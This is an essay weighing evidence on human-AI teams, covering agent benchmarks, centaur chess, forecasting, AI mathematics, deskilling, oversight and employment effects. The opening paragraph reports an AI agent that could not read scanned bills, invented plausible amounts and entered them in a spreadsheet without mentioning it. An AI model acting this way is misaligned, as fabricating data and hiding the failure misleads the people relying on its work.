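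On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two agents whose costs the researchers could estimate cost $0.94 and $2.39. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, and some failures were hard to spot. One agent that couldn't read scanned bills made up plausible amounts and entered them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it.

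The study's widely repeated figure of 68.7% comes from a small demonstration of teamwork, not from this main comparison. An agent called Manus had failed at some data-analysis work because it couldn't find its way through the files. In Wang and colleagues' demonstration, a person collected the right files, and Manus then completed the analysis correctly in 68.7% less time than a person working alone. The figure measures time saved, not improved quality. If the person alone took an hour, the analysis now took about 19 minutes.

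The demonstration is still a good example of a team combining its members' strengths, since the person alone was slow and the agent alone was wrong. The extra try probably wasn't the only reason Manus succeeded, since it had still failed to get past the files when given a description of how people did the task. But the researchers chose work that the agent had failed at for a reason a person could easily fix, so the result is weak evidence of how much time a team would save on other work.

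About a quarter of the professionals chose to use AI tools. Those who used AI for a particular step worked 24.3% faster than people without it, while those who had it do the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and correct its work. These figures come from only about a dozen people, who decided for themselves how to use AI. Wang and colleagues also think the people who handed over whole tasks may have been less skilled to begin with.

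METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a similar slowdown in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on software projects they knew well, and took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, even though they believed it had made them faster. That result is now mainly of historical interest. In a 2026 follow-up with newer tools, METR's estimates suggested a speed-up, but it considered them unreliable because many programmers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI. Both trials measured uplift in speed by comparing people with and without AI, and neither tested AI alone.

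Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, compared agents working alone with agents that got feedback from a person. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UpBench*, describe the 322 jobs in the test, all of which clients had posted and paid for. Expert freelancers broke each job down into 5 to 20 criteria and marked the agents' work as passing or failing each one. VentureBeat reports some of the results:

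| Agent and type of work | Jobs completed alone | Jobs completed after human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data science | 64% | 93% |
| GPT-5, engineering and architecture | 30% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, sales and marketing | 17% | 31% |

Each round of feedback took a person about 20 minutes. Upwork's headline claim that feedback raises completion rates by "up to 70%" seems to refer to relative increases. For example, the rise from 30% to 50% is 20 percentage points, or a relative increase of 67%.

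Yi and colleagues work for Upwork, and the experts who wrote the criteria and graded the work were Upwork freelancers. The company has a clear interest in this result. It makes its money from freelancers' work, and its finance chief has said that investors' fears of AI taking that work had held down its valuation. It is also building a system to coordinate freelancers and agents.

The test compared agents working alone with agents helped by people, and it showed that people improved the agents' work. It apparently had no human-alone condition, so it can't show whether agents improved people's work. A freelancer had already completed every job to the client's satisfaction, so people alone would probably have scored well. Agents more plausibly save people time, since a person might spend an hour on feedback instead of days on the job. VentureBeat also doesn't mention a comparison with agents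 revising their own work without human help, which might have produced some of the same gain. Upwork deliberately chose simple jobs worth less than $500, and newer agents would probably complete more of them alone.

### The cost of coordinating

A new team member brings knowledge, but the others then have to explain things to the newcomer, divide the work again and settle more disagreements. Psychologists call the performance lost this way *process loss*. It may explain why adding a second person improved the average quality of proposals at Procter & Gamble so little once people had AI.

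In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) studied process loss using simulated people, all played by the same language model as the agent. The agent worked alone, with a simulated data analyst, with a simulated researcher, or with both. The teams answered 38 questions about archaeological data, such as in which century copper first peaked. Each of 13 versions of the team tried every question three times, for a total of 1,482 sessions.

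| Team | No added structure | With structure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.71 | – |
| Agent and data analyst | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Agent and both | 0.63 | 0.76 |

Without structure, the largest team did worst, even though its members exchanged the most messages. On the copper question, the data analyst asked for broader evidence, but nothing obliged the agent to act on the request. It answered that the first peak was in the 9th century BCE, but the correct answer was the 35th century BCE.

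Under this structure, the team wrote a shared record before starting of who knew what, who was responsible for what, and what evidence the answer needed. It then decided which of the agent's actions needed approval, and from whom. On the copper question, the analyst's check now came before the agent edited its answer, and the team got it right. In the three-member team, neither step worked as well without the other. The shared record alone raised the score from 0.63 to 0.69, and approvals that the researchers had assigned in advance raised it only to 0.64. Agreeing on responsibilities seems to help more when the team also has to act on them.

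The best team's lead over the study's AI-alone condition (0.76 versus 0.71) is small enough to be chance. Even a larger lead couldn't have demonstrated human-AI complementarity, because no people took part. The simulated colleagues had different instructions but the same underlying knowledge, so they had less to contribute than real experts would. But coordination was easier for them than it would be for people. The structured three-member team exchanged 18 messages per session, compared with about 6 without the structure, and real colleagues would have needed time to read and answer them all.

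## Does the human contribution last as AI improves?

A person can stop being useful to a human-AI team because the AI improves until there is almost nothing left for them to correct, or because they lose the skill they contributed.

As the X-ray example showed, a stronger AI leaves the doctor fewer errors to fix and more right answers that she could mistakenly overrule. If the AI read 98 of the 100 X-rays correctly and she could fix only one of its two errors, overruling a single correct reading would cancel her contribution.

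### Chess players and their engines

Chess is the usual example for this question, because people have teamed up with engines (chess-playing programs) for almost thirty years, in teams called centaurs. Garry Kasparov, who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, tried the idea the next year against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls that he had just beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but they drew 3–3 when each had a computer. He thought the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. That is plausible, but six games are weak evidence. Both players had computers, so the match doesn't test whether a centaur beats an engine alone.

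The more famous event is a 2005 online "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and programs. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that in the final they beat a Russian grandmaster, who had a strong colleague and computers of his own, by 2.5 to 1.5. Kasparov's often-repeated conclusion was that a weak human with a machine and a better process can beat a strong computer alone, and even a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

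The records support part of that. People clearly helped. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. Both entries from Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer, had already been eliminated. One engine playing without help also reached the quarter-finals, but a grandmaster with a weaker machine outclassed it.

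The part about process is Kasparov's interpretation. Nobody measured it, and the winners took the final with just one win and three draws. In their own account, ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), preparation mattered a lot. Stephen had tested the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of earlier games, and he was still following his preparation at move 17. The pair also knew which kinds of position each of their engines misjudged. The result is less surprising given that they were weak players but expert users of engines. Their team later stood only 33rd, after 65 games, in the freestyle rating list that Nickel (2007) published in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*.

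Engines were catching up by 2007. In June of that year, a 32-processor machine playing on its own finished first among 112 entrants in the main stage of the sixth Freestyle tournament, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). But it came sixth in the ten-player final. In the first round, a centaur (a human playing with an engine) steered it into a sharp opening line, and it detected the decisive sacrifice two or three moves too late.

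The economist Tyler Cowen had praised centaurs, teams of a human and a chess engine, in a book. In *What are humans still good for?* (2013), on the blog Marginal Revolution, he reported that some players on a chess forum thought the human no longer added anything in ninety-minute games, but still did when a move could take a day.

A large tournament a few months later, played at about that speed, gave slight evidence against the doubters. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, gives the results after 18 of the 29 rounds. Centaurs had played 96 games against engines on their own, winning 24, drawing 59 and losing 13. If the two sides were equally strong, the decisive games would split at least this unevenly about one time in ten. The centaurs also had White more often, and 20 of their 24 wins came with it. They scored about 65% with White and 44% with Black, so Nickel concluded that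 their advantage lay mainly in the opening. Against one private engine on powerful hardware they broke even, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws.

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan used a newer engine to grade the moves in games from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the move that the newer engine rated best, but slightly fewer than half of the places for making the smallest errors. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some of the engines that played had much more time to calculate.

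By 2017 the difference between centaurs and engines playing alone had more or less disappeared. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, by a participant called Ozymandias, gives unofficial tables for a large online tournament after about 20 rounds. Two engine-only entries led with 11.5 points from 20 games, and the best centaurs had 11. Ozymandias corrected some of the results by his own judgment.

### What correspondence chess adds

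Any remaining human contribution should appear in correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days for each move. The 32nd world championship final ran from 2020 to 2022. A forum post, *32nd iccf wc statistics*, reports that 119 of its 136 games were draws and that one player lost 13 of the other 17. Excluding his games, 116 of the remaining 120 were draws.

Jon Edwards won that final with two wins and 14 draws, and he admits in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that one of the wins came from a clerical error. A few years earlier, he could still win by research. In one game he played a rook move that gave him a winning endgame. No engine of the time rated the move highly, because its point lay too many moves ahead. After engines based on neural networks arrived, the main hope he saw left for people was slow manoeuvring in a locked position. He tried this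 in the final, but needed 37 moves to provoke one pawn advance. Forcing the next would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules count as a draw.

Since then, winning has become even harder. Nickel (2025) reports in *Not all draws are the same* that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments now end in draws. Organisers are testing a scoring system that distinguishes between types of draws.

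These figures come from centaurs playing other centaurs. They show that whatever people add is no longer enough to beat another well-equipped team, but leave open whether an engine would do as well alone, or whether people make it worse. In *Centaur Math* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that anyone who departed from the AI's moves today would play worse. He is probably right, given how strong engines have become, but this is an inference. The tournament results show centaurs ahead in 2005, probably slightly ahead in 2014, and level in 2017.

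### Forecasting

Forecasting seems to be reaching the same point much faster. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI bots the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. It combines each team's answers into one forecast. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series:

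| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant. The best individuals still stand out, but the number who beat every bot fell from nine of the ten professionals in the spring to four in the summer. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also put AI about level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions. He thinks it is less clear how well AI handles conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance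 of a stock-market crash.

Parity is a good starting point for a team if the two sides make different mistakes. Metaculus found signs of this in the spring. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots were behind on yes-or-no questions and ahead on numerical ones, though the samples were small. Metaculus didn't score a team that combined professionals and bots.

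*AIA Forecaster* (2025), from Bridgewater AIA Labs, comes closest to such a test. Its AI was less accurate than the consensus of prediction markets, where people bet on events, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the markets alone. Bots may also trade in those markets, so this is only roughly a human-AI team.

A weaker forecaster can improve on a stronger one, but only up to a point. Write *s* for the typical size of the stronger forecaster's errors, *w* for the weaker one's, and *r* for the correlation between them. If neither forecaster is systematically too high or too low, the best weighted average gives the weaker one some positive weight only when

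*r* < *s* ÷ *w*

Suppose a person's typical error is 12 points, the AI's is 10, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The ratio of the AI's error to the person's is 0.83, which is above the correlation, so the person helps, and the best mixture has a typical error of about 9.3. Now suppose the AI's error falls to 6 while the person's error and the correlation stay the same. The ratio falls to 0.5, equal to the correlation, and the best mixture gives the person's estimate no weight.

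Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* for combining superforecasters with AI. That may well be right today, but the formula gives no reason to expect it to stay right. A team's performance also depends on how much weight its weaker members get. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the −0.26 of the ten best.

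### Mathematics

On 19 August 2026, Fortnow wrote that mathematics had entered its own centaur period, in which mathematicians and AI were strongest together. Mathematicians could still prove theorems that AI couldn't, and AI could prove some that mathematicians hadn't. He compared the AI to a pretty good PhD student with very broad knowledge who still needs direction and encouragement, and whose work needs checking.

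Seven weeks later, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. So on those 372 problems, the model mostly managed without the direction and encouragement that Fortnow had in mind.

The evidence on verification is more mixed. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. But about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which works on such proofs. A person no longer has to follow every step of those proofs, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem.

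People also chose the 4,000 problems, which mathematicians had posed because they thought the answers would matter. Explaining the results to other people is another job, which grows with the number of results. Fortnow himself relies on this point when he writes that mathematics is ultimately about understanding the principles behind theorems, which he considers a human endeavour.

The release gives results for the AI working alone but not for a human-AI team. The model reported no progress on about nine in ten problems, and a mathematician working with it might have solved some of those. So Fortnow could still be right that the pair is stronger on the remaining problems.

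### Are centaurs always temporary?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in 2018 that "centaurs", teams of a human and an AI, were never likely to be a stable arrangement, because there was no reason to expect engines to stop improving. The comment was reposted by avturchin (2018) as *Gwern about centaurs*. By Gwern's count, centaurs lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go. On this argument, the same should happen wherever the AI keeps improving and the person doesn't.

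One reader objected that you can't generalise from games with limited options and complete information to everything people do. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov had made the same generalisation when they liked the conclusion. This is a fair criticism of Cowen and Kasparov, but it doesn't show that the generalisation is sound.

But incomplete information seems to protect people less than the objection assumes. Forecasters work with very incomplete information, and their lead over the bots almost vanished within a year. Cowen's 2013 post also mentions a claim that centaurs couldn't beat the machine at poker, where the cards are hidden. People do have an advantage when they know something the AI doesn't, as the radiologists with the patient's clinical history did, but only until somebody gives the AI that information.

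Another reply is that a job bundles many tasks, and automating some makes the rest more valuable. In Coey's (2026) simple model, every unit of output needs both a task that AI can do and a bottleneck task that it can't. Suppose a programmer spends half her time writing code and half agreeing with colleagues on what to build. Halving the time spent on agreement cuts the total time for each unit of output by a quarter, so she produces a third more. If AI has already reduced the coding time to nothing, halving the time spent on agreement doubles her output.

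The person's remaining work has become more valuable, but so has automating it. Coey expects firms to remove the bottlenecks one at a time, with each removal making the next bottleneck intolerable, until the centaur age ends. How long that takes depends on how hard the last few bottlenecks are to remove, which the model doesn't specify.

In Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018), Cowen agreed that for now people should not interfere with AlphaZero, an engine that had taught itself chess and overtaken the older programs. But he suggested that once there were several such engines, they would sometimes disagree, and a person could look into the disagreements. However, as his own earlier post noted, the closer the engines get to perfection, the harder it is for a person to sense which of them to trust. Software can also reconcile differing outputs,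 as Metaculus does when it combines ten bots' forecasts into one.

These replies all rely on something people do or know better than AI, so they would fail if AI became better than people at every task. The reply that people supply the goals would still hold. The rules of chess define winning, but no rule determines whether a patient should accept a risky operation for a chance of a longer life. That choice would still belong to the patient even if an AI became very good at predicting it.

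This is a much smaller role than the one most human-AI teams give people now. It is a reason to ask the patient what she wants. It isn't a reason to have a radiologist check every scan, which only makes sense if the radiologist catches errors. (Whether people would keep their jobs and wages in that world is a separate question.)

### When the person gets worse

The human contribution can also decline because people lose skills. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators would lose the skills they no longer practised, and there is now some direct evidence from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths at the end of 2021. Doctors then used the AI for some colonoscopies but not for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies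 done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

Before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall of 6 percentage points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

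That fall is large for three months, perhaps suspiciously so. The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so other changes that winter could have contributed. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. Even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. Since the AI should have made up for at least some lost skill, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too.

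These results also show how comparing examinations with and without AI only after its introduction can miss skill loss. In that period, the rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, a gain of about 3 points. But the teams' rate was about 3 points lower than the doctors' own rate before the introduction. If the decline in the unaided rate was real deskilling, part of AI's apparent benefit arose because AI had made the doctors worse at working without it.

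People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior programmers completed two short tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken right afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill most relevant to checking an AI's code. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

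How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Those who handed the coding over to it mostly scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or asked questions about the code it had written, scored 65% or more. Participants chose how to use it, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The experiment covers about an hour with one library, so it can't show what happens over a career. Still, the result runs against the commercial interest of Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant.

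In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomised whether nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that gave hints instead of answers, or no AI. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the hint-giving version did far better in practice than those without AI, but only about as well on the exam. So the harm isn't inevitable, but the hint-giving version didn't clearly improve what students could do alone on that exam.

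Skill loss is most dangerous for a team that relies on a person to catch the AI's errors. Suppose an AI gets 10% of cases wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of those errors, so 4% of cases end up wrong. A new version gets only 5% wrong, but the reviewer is now out of practice and catches only 20% of the errors. The team still gets 4% of cases wrong, so the better AI has not made it more accurate.

A better AI also gives reviewers less practice at catching errors. A reviewer who checks 50 cases a day will encounter an error about every two days if the AI is wrong once in 100 cases, but only about every 200 working days if it is wrong once in 10,000. She may well have stopped looking for errors by then. Besides the unaided practice that Bainbridge recommended, a hospital could plant known errors among the cases to keep reviewers alert and test whether they can still catch them.

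AI may eventually become so reliable that people's loss of skill barely reduces the team's accuracy, as seems to have happened with chess engines. The problem is the years before then, when the AI still makes mistakes that a skilled person would catch, but the people checking it have lost the skill to notice them.

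## Is augmentation a better goal than replacement?

Augmentation may be preferable even where an AI alone would be as accurate as a person using it. Its supporters argue that it protects wages, preserves ordinary people's influence, keeps somebody answerable for decisions, and leaves somebody able to notice when the AI is wrong. These arguments rest on different premises, so an employer or government could accept one and reject the others.

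### The Turing Trap

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) makes the best-known economic argument for augmentation. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, which a machine passes if people can't tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, argues against focusing too much on human-like AI. An AI that does what a worker does can substitute for her, and the better it does so, the less she can demand and the more she depends on whoever controls it. If the AI instead extends what she can do, her employer still needs her, and she can insist on a share of the value created.

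Brynjolfsson also expects imitation to create less wealth. In his thought experiment, an inventor in ancient Greece automates every job of the time, such as herding sheep and making pots. The Greeks would have plenty of leisure but no vaccines or aeroplanes, because nobody was yet doing the work that led to them. Brynjolfsson wants something closer to Engelbart's plan to extend people's abilities, but he thinks technologists, executives and policymakers all have too much incentive to automate. A manager, for example, may find it easier to put a machine into an existing process than to invent a new one.

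The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe technology's effect on demand for labour in terms of tasks. Demand falls when machines take over tasks that people used to do (the *displacement effect*) and rises when technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines (the *reinstatement effect*). Automation also makes products cheaper, so customers may buy more of them, which creates more of the work that machines can't do.

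| Change | Hours of human work a month |
|---|---|
| 10,000 claims at two hours each | 20,000 |
| AI reads the documents (displacement) | −10,000 |
| Cheaper policies bring 2,000 more claims, at one hour each | +2,000 |
| New advisers help customers prevent fires and leaks (reinstatement) | +6,000 |
| Total after the change | 18,000 |

The insurer would need another 2,000 hours of new work to employ as many people as before, and it might not hire its former document readers as advisers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that displacement and the creation of new work roughly balanced in the United States for four decades after the Second World War, but that displacement was larger after that.

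AI has created some new jobs. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 6% said they had got a job that didn't exist before AI, and about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI. But the 3% is fewer than 40 people, and it leaves out jobs that companies decided not to advertise.

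A bigger problem for Brynjolfsson's argument is that a tool can extend what every worker does and still cut jobs. Suppose ten translators each translate ten pages a day, and a new tool doubles their output. They are all still translating, so this is augmentation. If clients want 100 pages a day whatever the price, the agency now needs only five translators. If the price halves along with the labour, the number it needs is

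10 × 2^ε ÷ 2

where ε is the *elasticity* of demand, a measure of how strongly customers respond to price. The agency needs about 7 translators if ε is 0.5, 10 if it is 1, and 14 if it is 1.5. Brynjolfsson makes the same point in later work with two colleagues. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, note that higher productivity can raise or reduce employment, depending partly on this elasticity.

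### One person's replacement, another's augmentation

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, also economists, reply that automating a task can augment more people than it replaces. London taxi drivers used to need years of study to memorise the city's streets. Satellite navigation automated that skill, so many people who could drive but didn't know the streets could do the job. An engineer trying to imitate an expert navigator would have fallen into Brynjolfsson's trap, yet more work became available to less specialised people. Agrawal and his colleagues conclude that researchers and policymakers should look at a technology's effects on jobs and incomes, whether or not its designers meant to copy a human skill.

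The same is happening in software. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use its model Claude. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, describes a quality inspector at a chemical plant who built a program to monitor filtration rates despite having no programming experience. It also describes a former airport operations manager who built software to track vehicles and learned from Claude that the language they were using was called Python.

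*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) recounts a less cheerful case from the same interviews, in which AI augmented executives but replaced junior analysts. The company decided it could do without the analysts because executives could now use AI to query its databases themselves.

So Agrawal and his colleagues seem right that a tool's design doesn't determine whom it helps. But specialists may still lose out, because their skill is worth less once everyone has it. And newcomers benefit only while the job includes something else that people still do. For example, automatic navigation helps a new taxi driver only until the car can drive itself.

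### Power over work and politics

Brynjolfsson worries about workers' political bargaining power as well as their pay. Workers who can strike can win concessions, and a government that depends on their taxes has a reason to listen to them. If AI did the work, people might lose this influence even with a generous income, and could then do little if the income stopped. The argument assumes that political influence depends on being economically useful and that augmentation keeps people useful.

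The first assumption is only partly true. Retired people have considerable influence in most democracies without doing paid work, because they vote. It is hard to know whether votes would protect people as well in a country where almost nobody's labour mattered, since no such country has existed.

The second assumption fails when a company keeps workers only as a matter of policy, although an AI could do their jobs equally well. A worker has bargaining power when her employer would struggle without her, so in this case her threat to leave carries little weight. Augmentation therefore preserves bargaining power only while people contribute something the AI can't, and chess and forecasting suggest that this may not last.

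Workers augmented by AI don't automatically get a share of the gains. Huxiu reports that of the AI uses with a clear benefit in Anthropic's interviews, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly benefited employees. One executive found that staff wouldn't say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to keep the ten hours a week for walking their dogs.

Agency can also mean having some control over one's work, which doesn't require doing all of it. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users. Over half hoped for an economy where they would collaborate with AI on meaningful work or where their careers would still matter, and just over half hoped AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs. Many must have wanted both. People who handed over more whole tasks were also more optimistic about AI's effect on their autonomy, pay and job security. They may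 already have been enthusiastic about AI, and frequent Claude users aren't typical workers. Still, the survey supports letting people choose what they hand over more than it supports keeping them involved in every task.

### Who answers for a decision

If a bank wrongly refuses a loan or a hospital misses a cancer, the person affected can reasonably expect somebody to correct the mistake and perhaps pay compensation. An AI can produce an explanation, but it can't pay damages, lose a professional licence or go to prison. This justifies having a human make or approve every important decision, as some people conclude, only if nobody outside the decision can be held responsible for it and the human who approves it has real control.

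Neither condition always holds. Owners and manufacturers are already held responsible for machines that run unattended. A building's owner, for example, can be liable for a faulty lift. A law could make a hospital liable for its diagnostic AI in the same way, and patients might find it easier to get compensation from the hospital than from an individual doctor.

A person with no real control over an automated system may still take the blame when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.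 Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. Bainbridge had explained decades earlier why people do badly at watching a machine when they rarely have to intervene.

Office work can put people in the same position without a crash. An employee who has to approve 1,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, even with no breaks, which is seldom enough time to find an error in a loan file. Customers take her signature to mean that a person has considered the case, though nobody has in any useful sense.

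The writer Cory Doctorow calls a worker like this a "reverse centaur" because she has to help a machine, often at its pace, instead of the machine helping her. Huxiu describes supervisors who use AI-generated reports on workload and error rates to ask staff in real time why their efficiency has dropped. A company could call such staff augmented because they are still involved in the task. The accountability argument works only if the person has enough time and information to disagree, and the authority to act on that disagreement.

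Meaningful human control can also reduce accuracy. In the study of bowel obstruction in children described earlier, the AI alone caught far more of the real cases than radiologists did with its help. At the study's rates, the team would miss 341 more of every 1,000 affected children than the AI alone. The AI alone would also raise more false alarms, and a later test might catch some of the missed cases. But a delay in treating this condition can kill a child, so a hospital that insisted on the human decision would need a better reason than having someone to hold responsible. A parent might well prefer to rely on the more accurate AI, with the hospital legally responsible for it.

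### Keeping someone who can notice errors

Another argument for augmentation is that people who take part in the work can catch an AI's mistakes. This argument assumes that the AI still makes mistakes people can recognise, and that working alongside it keeps them able to recognise those mistakes. Evidence that people can lose skill while using AI as an assistant casts some doubt on the second assumption.

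The amount of output AI agents produce also makes them difficult to oversee. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which means much of their oversight now depends on software too.

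Checking fewer cases properly may work better. The employee with 1,000 decisions to approve could instead choose 48 at random and spend ten minutes on each. If the AI gets 2% of decisions wrong, she will examine about one error a day. The other 19 or so errors will go through, but she will learn how often the AI fails and perhaps why, so that somebody can fix the cause. This arrangement replaces people in the task but keeps a few skilled enough to audit it. It would be a poor choice where a single error is disastrous.

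Someone has to train those auditors, though. Neely points out that junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing and defending database queries. The company that stopped hiring juniors saves their salaries now, but in ten years it may have nobody to check the executives' queries. Each company also has an incentive to let others do the training, since an experienced analyst can take a job elsewhere. Huxiu describes one law firm's response, in which AI now drafts some documents and junior lawyers review them with senior ones. That might teach judgment, although the juniors still get less practice at writing.

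### What a conversation log can show

If augmentation is a goal, people need a way to tell whether it is happening. The most detailed attempt to measure it is the Anthropic Economic Index, which uses an AI system to classify samples of conversations with Claude. It counts conversations as automation if they are *directive*, meaning the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, or *feedback loops*, such as pasting in one error message after another until the code works. It counts *task iteration* (working on something together), *validation* (asking for comments on one's own work) and *learning* as augmentation.

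Anthropic (2026) gives the following shares of conversations on its chat service, Claude.ai. The August figures are calculated from the changes it reports. The remaining conversations fit neither group.

| Conversations from | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

Automation overtook augmentation in August, and *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) suggested that users might be growing more confident about delegating. Three months later, augmentation was ahead again. Anthropic thinks new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to collaborate more. Its March report (Anthropic, 2026) found another slight rise in augmentation, to 53% in February according to PPC Land. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software use it much more for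 automation.

By June, people were increasingly giving Claude long tasks to carry out as an agent, and part of Anthropic's report that month compared how much Claude decided for itself in different products. The median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a single human prompt. The same person could be in either group, depending on which product they used.

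The labels can also depend on very small differences. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper that uses the Index data, labels each task as augmentation or automation, whichever has the larger share of its conversations. One task counts as augmentation because 48.23% of its conversations were augmentation and 47.87% were automation.

The main problem is that a log records only what happens in the conversation, and more data wouldn't solve it. HR Dive quotes Anthropic's example of a user who asks Claude for a complete memo, which looks like automation, and then edits it heavily. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), the first paper on the Index, adds that automating a simple task can enhance people's work when the task is part of a larger project they direct.

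The opposite error, counting replacement as augmentation, matters more for jobs. An executive who spends half an hour refining a database query with Claude would probably count as augmented, even if the company therefore didn't hire a junior analyst. The log wouldn't show that decision, who would have done the work without AI, whether the result was better, or what the employer did with the time saved. The Index measures how people use Claude, not what share of jobs is augmented or replaced.

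### What has happened to employment

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread loss of jobs in records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026. Employment in their sample had grown by about 6% since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and by about 4% in the 20% of jobs most exposed to AI.

Young workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Had it kept pace, it would now stand at 110% of its original level instead of 89%, so it is

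1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 19%

below where it would have been. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The young workers' gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and base pay has adjusted much less than employment. So far, then, AI seems more likely to have stopped people from getting jobs than to have forced existing workers to accept lower pay.

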